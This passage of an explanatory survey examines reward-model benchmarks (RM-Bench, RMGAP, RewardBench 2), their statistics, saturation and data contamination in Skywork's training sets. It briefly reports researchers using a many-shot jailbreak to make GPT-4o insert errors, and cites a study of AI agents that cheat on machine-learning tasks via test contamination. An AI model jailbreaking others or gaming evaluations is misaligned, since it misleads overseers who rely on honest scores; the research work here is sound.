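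To keep the author constant, Liu and colleagues took most chosen and rejected responses from the same model, GPT-4o. For chat, they used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt containing many examples of the unwanted behaviour, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers. People then checked that the original was correct and the altered version wrong. For math and code, they sampled several answers per prompt and used an answer key or unit tests to select one correct and one incorrect answer.

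GPT-4o's normal answers are long and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The researchers had the model remove the formatting from each answer to make a plain version, then summarize the plain version to make a concise one.

| Domain | Prompts | Average tokens in chosen responses (concise, plain, Markdown) | Average tokens in rejected responses (concise, plain, Markdown) |
|---|---|---|---|
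| Chat | 129 | 40, 351, 423 | 40, 406, 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25, 172, 385 | 29, 183, 438 |
| Math | 529 | 319, 500, 720 | 321, 504, 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503, 628, 664 | 488, 623, 658 |

(Liu and colleagues also give the number of chat prompts as 183, but the total of about 1,330 in *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, fits the smaller figure.)

Three chosen and three rejected versions make nine comparisons per prompt. Let $A_{st}$ be the accuracy when the chosen response has style $s$ and the rejected one has style $t$, with 1 for concise, 2 for plain and 3 for Markdown. The nine accuracies form a three-by-three matrix, which gives three scores:

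$$\text{Easy} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}) \qquad \text{Normal} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}) \qquad \text{Hard} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23})$$

The chosen response has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons and the less elaborate style in hard ones. A scorer that always picks the longer response would get close to 100% on easy comparisons, around 50% on normal ones and close to 0% on hard ones. It would average about 50% overall, the same as guessing.

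Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and published results for the top 20, including these five:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

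Thirteen of the 20 models scored below 50% on hard comparisons, where the response with the error is the more elaborate one. A model can score this low even if it judges content better than chance, because its preference for style also affects the score. The Skywork model had the best normal score, so it could often spot the error when both responses had the same style. On hard comparisons, its preference for the more elaborate response frequently outweighed the error, and it scored only 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code.

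The average can hide such preferences. BTRM and SOLAR have nearly the same average, but BTRM strongly favours elaborate responses and SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. That difference would matter to a developer worried about long-winded policies.

Nemotron scores correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness scores still clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in the safety domain, and overlapped heavily in math and code. Safety is also the domain where RM-Bench's pairs remain easy to tell apart. For the 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so both the author and the stock phrases of a refusal can reveal the label. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety.

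The evidence that RM-Bench predicts training results is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them across math, code and safety tasks, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and adding a fifth reward model could change either one considerably. They also used the hard score for math and safety but the normal score for code, reasoning that code varies less in style.

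Rewording each response three times gives nine comparisons, but they also add less information than nine comparisons between different responses would, because every rejected version contains the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues built a math test from one correct and one incorrect solution, each written in three styles, $r^2$ was 0.41 and 0.32 for their two policies. When they used correct solutions from three different models and incorrect solutions from three different models, with the same scoring, it was 0.89 and 0.71. In a smaller experiment on safety, with nine reward models, RM-Bench scores correlated negatively with best-of-n results.

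### Scores since then

RM-Bench averages have risen a lot. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 82.6% and the generative judge BR-RM-Qwen-14B at 85.9%. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% when it reasoned in writing before every verdict. The average is the mean of the easy, normal and hard scores, so a model at 88.2% must score at least 64.6% on hard comparisons, even if the other two scores are perfect. The below-chance results of 2024 therefore no longer describe the best models. Wu and colleagues also found that generative judges did better than scalar models on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones.

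RM-Bench still ranks models differently from RewardBench. In the same table, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has the highest RewardBench score, 95.1%, but gets 73.8% on RM-Bench. The model that scored 88.2% on RM-Bench gets 91.9% on RewardBench. Claims to lead also depend on which rivals a table includes. Chen and colleagues present their model as the best on RM-Bench with 76.1%, but their table does not include these higher-scoring models. RM-Bench remains in regular use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its five standard tests.

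### When style is part of quality

Defenders of style can reply that people care about it. A heading can make an answer easier to use, and a longer explanation may teach more. A reward model that ignored formatting and length would be worse at predicting what users like.

Whether controlling for style removes real signal depends on why style and quality are correlated. Matching lengths loses nothing when the better solution is shorter only because a person wrote it, but it removes useful content when the better answer is longer because it explains more. RM-Bench's chat pairs have this second problem. The concise chosen responses average 40 tokens, while the Markdown versions of the rejected responses average 489. Someone with an open-ended question might reasonably prefer a full answer with one small mistake to a single correct sentence, but RM-Bench counts that preference as an error.

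The objection is much weaker for code. Even the concise code responses average about 500 tokens, and the rejected program fails its tests, which good formatting can't make up for. The Skywork model's hard scores were particularly low in code and math, so the finding that style can override correctness doesn't depend on the debatable chat pairs.

Making reward models less sensitive to wording may also improve the outputs of models aligned with them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor changes to the input sometimes lowered the accuracy of leading reward models to well below chance. They then trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. When they used these reward models in alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained with a conventionally trained reward model.

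Chen and colleagues use a workable rule to label their training data, treating length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt specifically asks for them. But people's tastes still differ when a prompt says nothing about style. A benchmark can avoid this problem by stating in the prompt which style the user needs.

### RMGAP: the same content in four styles

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is such a benchmark, in effect the opposite of RM-Bench. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models from a pool of seven wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For math and code, programs checked that the responses were correct. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. In one task, defining armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with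 a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

A fixed preference for one style doesn't help here, because any two responses to a task appear together twice, once under each one's own prompt, and the correct order reverses. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of the four responses exactly 25% of the time. This includes one that measures only correctness, which would be ideal for RM-Bench's math and code pairs.

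Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy of 24 reward model configurations, at 70.0%, and picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four responses at once, did about as well, with 69.8% and 49.3%. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

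It is not entirely clear what these figures measure. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected only a 20% sample. The model that wrote the prompts had access to the responses and may have reused their vocabulary, which would give reward models a new shortcut, since they could match words between prompt and response. Zhou and Li did not check whether higher scores lead to better policies.

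RM-Bench and RMGAP can also lead to different choices. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B score almost the same on RM-Bench (70.0% and 70.1%), but URM leads by 2.7 points on RMGAP. The results for DPO models conflict. On RM-Bench, DPO models scored with their reference model beat scalar reward models trained on the same data, for all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. On RMGAP, the scalar version of Tülu 3 8B scored 62.7% and the DPO version 55.4%. The two studies used different models, so the kind of test may not be the only reason for the conflict, but a developer who consulted only one study could draw the wrong conclusion about which type is better.

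## Saturation and the harder benchmarks that followed

A benchmark is saturated when the top reward models all score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are little help in choosing between them. This can happen even when the labels are correct and the benchmark has no shortcuts. Researchers responded to RewardBench's saturation with harder tests, including its direct successor, RewardBench 2. Scores are lower on these tests, but a low score can result from the format or bad labels as well as from difficulty. Many of the gaps between entries are also small enough to be due to chance.

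### Three causes of a ceiling

Scores may stop rising because reward models have mastered the task. If so, the models would also score nearly perfectly on new items of the same kind, and only a different task could separate them.

Label errors can also cap the score, because a perfect judge loses marks on every wrong label and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the errors. When this happens, the best models typically all miss the same items, and people who re-examine those items agree with the models.

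Finally, a benchmark may have too few hard items. Suppose every strong model gets the same 900 of 1,000 pairs right, and two of these models get 60 and 80 of the remaining 100. They score 96% and 98%. A large difference in ability then looks small, and all the evidence for it comes from 100 pairs.

When ArmoRM-Llama3-8B averaged 90.8% over RewardBench's four main categories, the Chat Hard category accounted for 5.8 of the 9.2 points it lost. A model that is perfect everywhere else still needs 91.2% on Chat Hard to average 97.8%. Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, and 419 of them are LLMBar's trick questions. Much of the later progress therefore had to come from one kind of test.

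Label errors are harder to assess. People rechecked a sample of RewardBench's pairs for the RMB study, and the best reward models now match the benchmark's labels more often than those people did. The models may be better than a hurried annotator at spotting bugs and wrong solutions. They may also have learned patterns in how the pairs were built, such as that the correct math solutions are the short ones.

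### RewardBench's climb to 98%

Starling-RM-34B led the leaderboard at launch in March 2024. ArmoRM took first place later that year with 90.4%, followed by Skywork's first series, whose 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% and whose 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B then reached 95.1%. In July 2025, Zhilin Wang noted in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M had raised the record to 97.8%. He suspected that contamination had helped it, a possibility the next section examines.

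A benchmark database run by Stanford's AIMS Lab, with results for 118 models, now marks RewardBench as saturated, but researchers still report scores on it. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses it as one of three tests, and Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on fast and slow thinking, call it the most widely used reward model benchmark. Their results also show that RewardBench can now barely distinguish between many models. Seven of the ten scalar models in their main table score between 93.1% and 95.1% on RewardBench, but the same seven range from 70.0% to 82.6% on RM-Bench and from 62.9% to 73.4% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning and code.

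RM-Bench may not stay useful for much longer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which the 40M Skywork model averages 96.0%, and scores 93.5% on the hard comparisons that most reward models of 2024 got wrong more than half the time. Skywork published that result only nine months after RM-Bench was released.

### How RewardBench 2 was built

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and published the paper at ICLR 2026, whose website lists it as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The researchers started with around 3,000 prompts, checked them for overlap with twenty common tests of language models, and filtered them partly by hand. Twenty models wrote most of the responses. The researchers wanted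 a varied pool because they had found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

| Domain | Items | Source of the responses | Check on the labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | normal answers, and answers by models told to include subtle errors | two judge models had to agree | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | answers to a request with an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | verifier functions, then people | 66.3 |
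| Math | 183 | normal answers to users' questions | majority vote, then people | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | refusals and compliant answers to problematic requests | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | the rejected ones answer a slightly altered prompt | people checked the method, not each item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | short answers to questions with many correct answers | people | 90.6 |

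(The best scores are the highest for each domain in the paper's table of 21 leading models.)

In every domain except Ties, an item has one chosen and three rejected responses. For Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each item, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They also found that natural mistakes were the hardest kind of rejected response for reward models to detect, which supports the worry that planted errors are too easy. The final set uses both kinds because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

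In the instruction-following domain, a poor answer that obeys the added rule could be compared with a good answer that breaks it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher. Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by taking all four responses from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also removed rules that tended to ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

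The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. The researchers left out categories on which developers disagree, such as requests that treat the model as a person. The paper describes each item as one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. If the noncompliant response is always the correct choice, a reward model that always prefers refusals would score well here, although it would lose points on the harmless XSTest prompts in the original RewardBench.

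### Scoring questions with several right answers

Ties items are questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The score combines two conditions. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt $x$ and $W$ the set of wrong ones. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) > \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

The gap between correct and wrong answers must also be larger than the spread among the correct answers:

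$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.4 and the wrong answer "pink" 1.1. The gap is 1.3 and the spread is 0.6, so it meets both conditions. A model that gives the same answers 5.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0 also ranks the wrong answer last, but its gap is 0.5 and its spread is 3.5. In reinforcement learning, that model would reward a policy more for changing "violet" to "red" than for changing "pink" to "violet", which might teach it to name the same colour every time. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't affect either condition, so models with different score ranges remain comparable.

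Ai2's leaderboard averages the six domains with equal weight. Ties has 102 items and Focus has 495, so one Ties item moves the overall score nearly five times as much as one Focus item.

### How much of the drop comes from the format

The leading models on RewardBench typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. As with RewardMATH, part of this drop comes from the stricter format. If its errors were independent, a reward model that scores the better response higher in 90% of pairwise comparisons would score it above all three worse responses only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time.

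The three comparisons are not fully independent, since they all involve the same chosen response. If a reward model scores that response too low, the response may lose to several rivals at once. With random scoring, the chosen response wins half of all single comparisons but beats all three rivals 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% ($0.5^3$) expected if the comparisons were independent. If all scores contain normally distributed errors of the same size, a model with 90% pairwise accuracy would rank the chosen response above all three rivals about 78% of the time.

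The table compares four models' actual scores, reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with the scores expected if errors were independent.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench score cubed | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
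| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

On this estimate, the format accounts for between half and two thirds of each drop, though its true share is probably smaller because the errors are correlated. The new material is therefore also harder, but when a model's score falls from 95% to 76%, its error rate on individual comparisons rises by less than 19 percentage points.

The difficulty also varies by domain. Of the 21 leading models, 10 score above 95% on Focus and 17 score above 90% on Safety, so these domains are close to saturation. Most of the room for improvement is in instruction following, where only three of the models exceed 55%.

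### How precise the ranking is

Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders when the leaderboard opened, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). It is now seventh in the paper's table, with 77.7. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is first with 84.1, followed by LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a judge model from Contextual AI, with 82.1. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 84.1 as the second-highest score in its comparison, so at least one newer system reportedly scores higher. The general-purpose models in the paper's table date from 2025, so it doesn't show how their successors would rank.

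These scores come from one particular set of items. A different 1,865 items, collected in the same way, would give each model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If items are independent, and domain $d$ has $n_d$ items on which a model's accuracy is $p_d$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

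INF-ORM averages 76.5, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if each Ties item is treated as passed or failed. Its 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 2.2 points in each direction. Instruction following, Math and Ties contain only a quarter of the items but contribute 85% of the variance, because each has the same weight as the larger domains.

The models ranked 8th to 15th score between 76.7 and 75.3, a range of 1.4 points. They include Claude Opus 4, INF-ORM and a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters. These averages give a developer little reason to prefer the 8th model to the 15th.

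The comparison can be made more precise, because every model faces the same items. An unusually hard set lowers both scores in a pair and leaves the difference between them largely unchanged. Only items on which the two models disagree provide evidence about which is better. If model A alone is right on a share $b$ of $N$ equally weighted items, and model B alone on a share $c$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

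$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If two models each get 76% of 1,865 items right and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 36% of the items, and the standard error of the difference between their scores will be 1.4 points. If they disagree on only 15%, it falls to 0.9. A lead of 1.4 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if they disagreed on fewer than about a tenth of the items. Closely related models may disagree that rarely, and there are many of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used very similar training data. But the calculation requires each model's result on each item, which a table of averages doesn't provide.

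The top-ranked Skywork model's two-point lead over LMUnit is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if errors are unrelated. Nearly all of the lead comes from instruction following, where Skywork gets 19 more of the 160 items right. The two models' averages across the other five domains are nearly identical.

Using only part of the benchmark increases the standard error. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 items from each of the other five domains to develop its method, which leaves 60 instruction-following items and 83 math items for testing. For a model with INF-ORM's accuracies, the standard error of the five-domain average would be about 1.7 points. That average also isn't comparable with the leaderboard's.

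### Why the winner's score is too high

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Each score depends on both the model's ability and its luck in the choice of items, so ranking by score favours models that had good luck. Suppose eight models all had a true accuracy of 76% and a standard error of 1.1 points, with unrelated errors. On average, the highest score would be about 1.6 points too high and the lowest 1.6 points too low, so the leaderboard would appear to have a clear winner and a clear loser even though the models were equally good. Errors shared between models reduce this effect but don't remove it.

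*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on 14 language model benchmarks. The method draws thousands of smaller random samples from a benchmark's tasks and ranks the models in each one. It then measures how far the winner's score in each sample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark, and scales the result to the full number of tasks. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks.

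On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was inflated by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. When they grouped models whose plausible ranks overlapped, 13 of the 173 models fell into the leading group. They tested the correction for inflation by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

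None of the 14 was a reward model benchmark, so these figures don't transfer directly, but the cause is the same. Keeping the items secret would not remove it, because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the test. A larger benchmark would help, but the inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Whether harder means more informative

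A benchmark that half the models fail can separate them better than one they all pass, but only if better models are more likely to pass. Items can also be hard because their labels are wrong or because the correct choice is a matter of taste. If the labels were random, no model could be expected to score above 50%. Low scores on a benchmark leave room for improvement, but they don't show that a model needs better judgement to score higher.

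Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer tests to see whether the benchmarks agree. Overall, scores on the other tests rose with RewardBench scores, but as RewardBench scores went from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the other tests could rise, fall or stay the same. The harder tests also disagree with one another, so replacing RewardBench with one of them does not settle how the models rank. The lowest correlation that Zhilin Wang cites from the report is 0.03, between RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

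Malik and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.89 between the same two tests. They used 17 reward models they trained themselves, including three very bad ones trained on reversed preferences. Any reasonable benchmark will put those three at the bottom, which raises the correlation without showing that the benchmarks rank good models similarly. Readers can use the published scores to repeat the calculation for different groups of models.

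| Reward models compared | Correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE human votes |
|---|---|
| 17 models trained by Malik and colleagues | 0.89 |
| the same without the three trained on reversed preferences | 0.46 |
| the same without the four lowest scorers on RewardBench 2 | 0.14 |
| 31 leading open models in the Skywork report | 0.03 |
| eight earlier open models in the Skywork report's main table | 0.80 |
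| the same eight plus GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 |

With so few models, most of these values are very uncertain. They still show that the correlation depends heavily on which models are compared, so neither 0.89 nor 0.03 is a fixed property of the two benchmarks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match human votes better than any of the eight open models but score only about 65 on RewardBench 2, and adding them removes most of the correlation.

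Sampling error can't explain correlations near zero. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, a sampling error of 1.1 points would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.94. A more likely reason is that the benchmarks measure different things. RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness and following instructions, while PPE's votes record what people liked.

By contrast, RewardBench 2 agrees closely with the original RewardBench. The correlation was 0.97 across the 17 models and 0.90 without the three bad ones. Malik and colleagues found weaker agreement among models from other developers and suggested that those developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

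The best choice of reward model can depend on which benchmark is used. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on diffusion reward models, list three older models whose averages over six benchmarks are almost identical, at 61.6 to 61.9. On RewardBench 2, Eurus-RM-7b scores 58.1, InternLM2-7B-Reward 53.4 and Starling-RM-34B 45.5. On RMB the order is reversed, with Starling at 72.0, InternLM2 at 67.1 and Eurus at 65.5. Skywork's smallest second-generation model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores about five points below ArmoRM on both versions of RewardBench but beats it on the other five tests in the Skywork report.

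The contrast is even greater on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. InternLM2-7B-Reward trails Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by more than 30 points on RewardBench 2. On the personalized test, it scores higher in two of three subject areas, by 4.7 and 3.1 points, and lower in the third by less than a point. This test is hard too, since even Gemini 3 Flash scores below 76% in every area, but the difficulty comes from a skill that RewardBench 2 doesn't measure.

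## Contamination and data selected to raise the score

The third premise behind a leaderboard rank is that no model earned its score through exposure to the test. RewardBench's pairs have been public since March 2024, so a developer can train on them by accident or on purpose. Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark prompts or responses, copied or reworded. Selection overfitting, which can occur without any leaked items, happens when a developer chooses data, settings or checkpoints by their benchmark score, so that the score rises more than the ability it measures.

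### How a test gets into a score

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine learning tasks, lists several ways test material reaches a model. They include copied items, paraphrases, data from a shared source and repeated scoring on the same test set, and each leaves different evidence.

| Route | What the developer's training process receives | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
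| Copied items | the benchmark's own text | long runs of identical words in the training data, or an unusually large loss of accuracy on reworded items |
| Reworded items | the same items in different words | matches in meaning, or lower accuracy on newly written items than on either wording |
| Shared sources | text from a dataset that the benchmark also used | records that trace both to one origin, and lower accuracy on items from elsewhere |
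| Selection overfitting | only the benchmark score | records of the developer's experiments, or a lead that shrinks on new tests |

Training on copies of test items can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.5% on six math and science tests after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on slightly fewer examples, including three copies of every test item, averaged 53.3%.

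Contamination is harder to detect when the test items have been reworded before training. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on test items scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. Models trained on the paraphrases showed no such advantage, but their contamination was detectable with newly written items, on which their accuracy was 33.4 points lower than on the paraphrases.

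The effect of contamination on a reward model also depends on which part of a benchmark item leaks. A model trained on the prompt, both benchmark responses and the label can memorize which response was chosen. A model trained on only the prompt, with other responses, may learn something about the topic but doesn't learn which benchmark response was chosen.

Selection overfitting comes partly from luck and partly from a real fit to the benchmark's quirks. Luck inflates the score of the best of many variants, just as it inflates the top score on a leaderboard. As an example of real fit, a developer who keeps whichever data raises the score may end up with data that trains the model to prefer short math solutions. The resulting advantage would persist on new items made in the same way and disappear only on a test built differently.

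Choosing data by benchmark score can be reasonable, and it misleads only to the extent that the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Malik and colleagues offer RewardBench 2 as a target for developers to improve against, at least for best-of-n selection.

### The Skywork preference set

In September 2024, Skywork released two reward models and the preference pairs used to train them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team reduced 378,000 public pairs to 81,973. Almost three quarters of the final set came from Magpie, a family of datasets made by giving a chat model only the opening of a conversation, with no request in it. The model writes a plausible user request and then answers it. ArmoRM, the earlier RewardBench leader, scored five answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected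 responses.

The Skywork team ranked the Magpie pairs by their average ArmoRM score. They kept the top 30% for math and for code, and the top 10% for everything else. Training the larger model on this selection instead of all 378,000 pairs raised its RewardBench score from 92.6% to 93.8%, which put it in first place.

Nathan Lambert then searched the set for text from RewardBench and published the results and the script in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script compares only prompts and counts a match when two prompts share at least one sequence of 7 to 13 words. The table groups his counts, which total 673, and shows them beside the size of each part of RewardBench.

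| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Pairs | Matches as a share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM Math | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| HumanEvalPack (six languages) | 297 | 984 | 30% |
| Refusals | 63 | 200 | 32% |
| AlpacaEval | 32 | 290 | 11% |
| MT-Bench | 10 | 105 | 10% |
| LLMBar | 36 | 419 | 9% |
| XSTest | 2 | 404 | under 1% |
| Do Not Answer | 0 | 136 | 0% |

These shares are upper limits because the script checks six parts of the Skywork set in turn and records a benchmark prompt again each time it finds a match in another part.

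Some of the matches are certainly copies. The script scores each match by how many sequences of 7 to 13 words the two prompts share, and a run of $w$ identical words (for $w$ of at least 13) contains $7w - 63$ of them. Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294, exactly what unbroken runs of 313, 59 and 51 words would give. The longest is a request to play a guessing game about the user's personality, and two people would not write the same 313 words independently.

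Seven words in a row can match by chance. "What is the smallest positive integer such that" is eight words long and could open hundreds of unrelated math problems. Coding prompts share templates too. The 297 code matches also count many problems more than once, because HumanEvalPack has the same problems in all six languages. Each language has between 44 and 53 matches, so about fifty problems probably account for most of the total.

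Lambert called the overlap unintentional. He located the problem in a part of Magpie whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written. He thought Meta had probably trained that model on some of the same prompts, which it then reproduced, but said the origin of each prompt needed more checking. The benchmark also contributed to the overlap, because some of its LLMBar prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. A developer could therefore cause contamination through a shared source without ever opening RewardBench.

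The Skywork team ran Lambert's script and found 5,402 matching prompts in their training data. They removed the 4,957 matching pairs in the Llama 3.1 405B portion and released the rest of the dataset as version 0.2. Ai2 added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the original version.

After the cleaning, the script still found 460 matching RewardBench prompts, 213 fewer than before. The team had removed about 23 training pairs for every benchmark prompt that stopped matching. Either stock phrases or a language model that wrote the same memorized request many times could produce that ratio, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which did.

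### Scores after the cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned set with the same settings. If the overlap had inflated Skywork's scores, this should have lowered them.

| RewardBench category | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
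| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both averages rose by about half a point, which is roughly the standard error of a single score, so cleaning probably made little difference. Both models improved even on Reasoning, which contains 530 of the 673 matches. The team also removed every matching pair, including those in the other portions, and got nearly the same results.

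This is probably because prompts had leaked without the benchmark's labels. Llama generated Magpie's responses and ArmoRM labeled them, so the pairs did not reveal which RewardBench response was labeled as chosen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preference labels in many of the removed pairs also conflicted with RewardBench's, but they did not test this.

Other training sets have the same problem. The script found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K, a popular mixture of older datasets, and for 381 in Nectar. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained on Preference 700K scored 86.9%, while the model trained on the team's own original set, which had fewer matches, scored 92.5%. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the number of matching prompts is a poor guide to how much contamination raises a score.

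Selection overfitting is harder to rule out, because searching the training data for copied text can't detect it. Liu and colleagues compared eight training losses by their RewardBench scores, and the best five were within half a point of each other. They chose the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so selecting a loss this way probably did little harm. After the release, they filtered the data further with several language models and added about 20,000 discarded Magpie pairs. The larger model's score rose to 96.8%. They held the new models back for more testing and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal for RLHF.

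### Skywork-Reward-V2

For Skywork's second series, released in July 2025, Liu and colleagues used far more data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and curated them in two stages. In the first stage, people verified a set of pairs, starting from the cleaned 80,000. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human verdicts as examples. The team trained a reward model on those pairs, tested it on the human-verified ones, retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each one it got wrong, and had language models label those too. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

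The second stage involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified data helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep, leaving 26 million for training. The team chose checkpoints by accuracy on their own human-verified pairs rather than on public benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution against overfitting to the benchmarks through checkpoint selection, but it doesn't remove benchmark text that was already in the public sources.

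Skywork's flagship 40M model, which reached 97.8% on RewardBench, was trained on a further 14 million pairs. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang thought its results were too good to be true. It scored 89% on RMB, where the previous best was 74%. On JudgeBench, it roughly matched o3-mini-high, a reasoning model that generates thousands of tokens per comparison, while using about as much compute as generating one token. At the time, Skywork had not released the data and had no plans to.

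Nearly all the benchmarks had been public since October 2024. Wang said the team might have removed text that matched them, as they had for version 0.2, but doubted how much this would catch. Text matching misses paraphrases, and it can miss multiple-choice questions with options reordered or labelled "a." instead of "A)".

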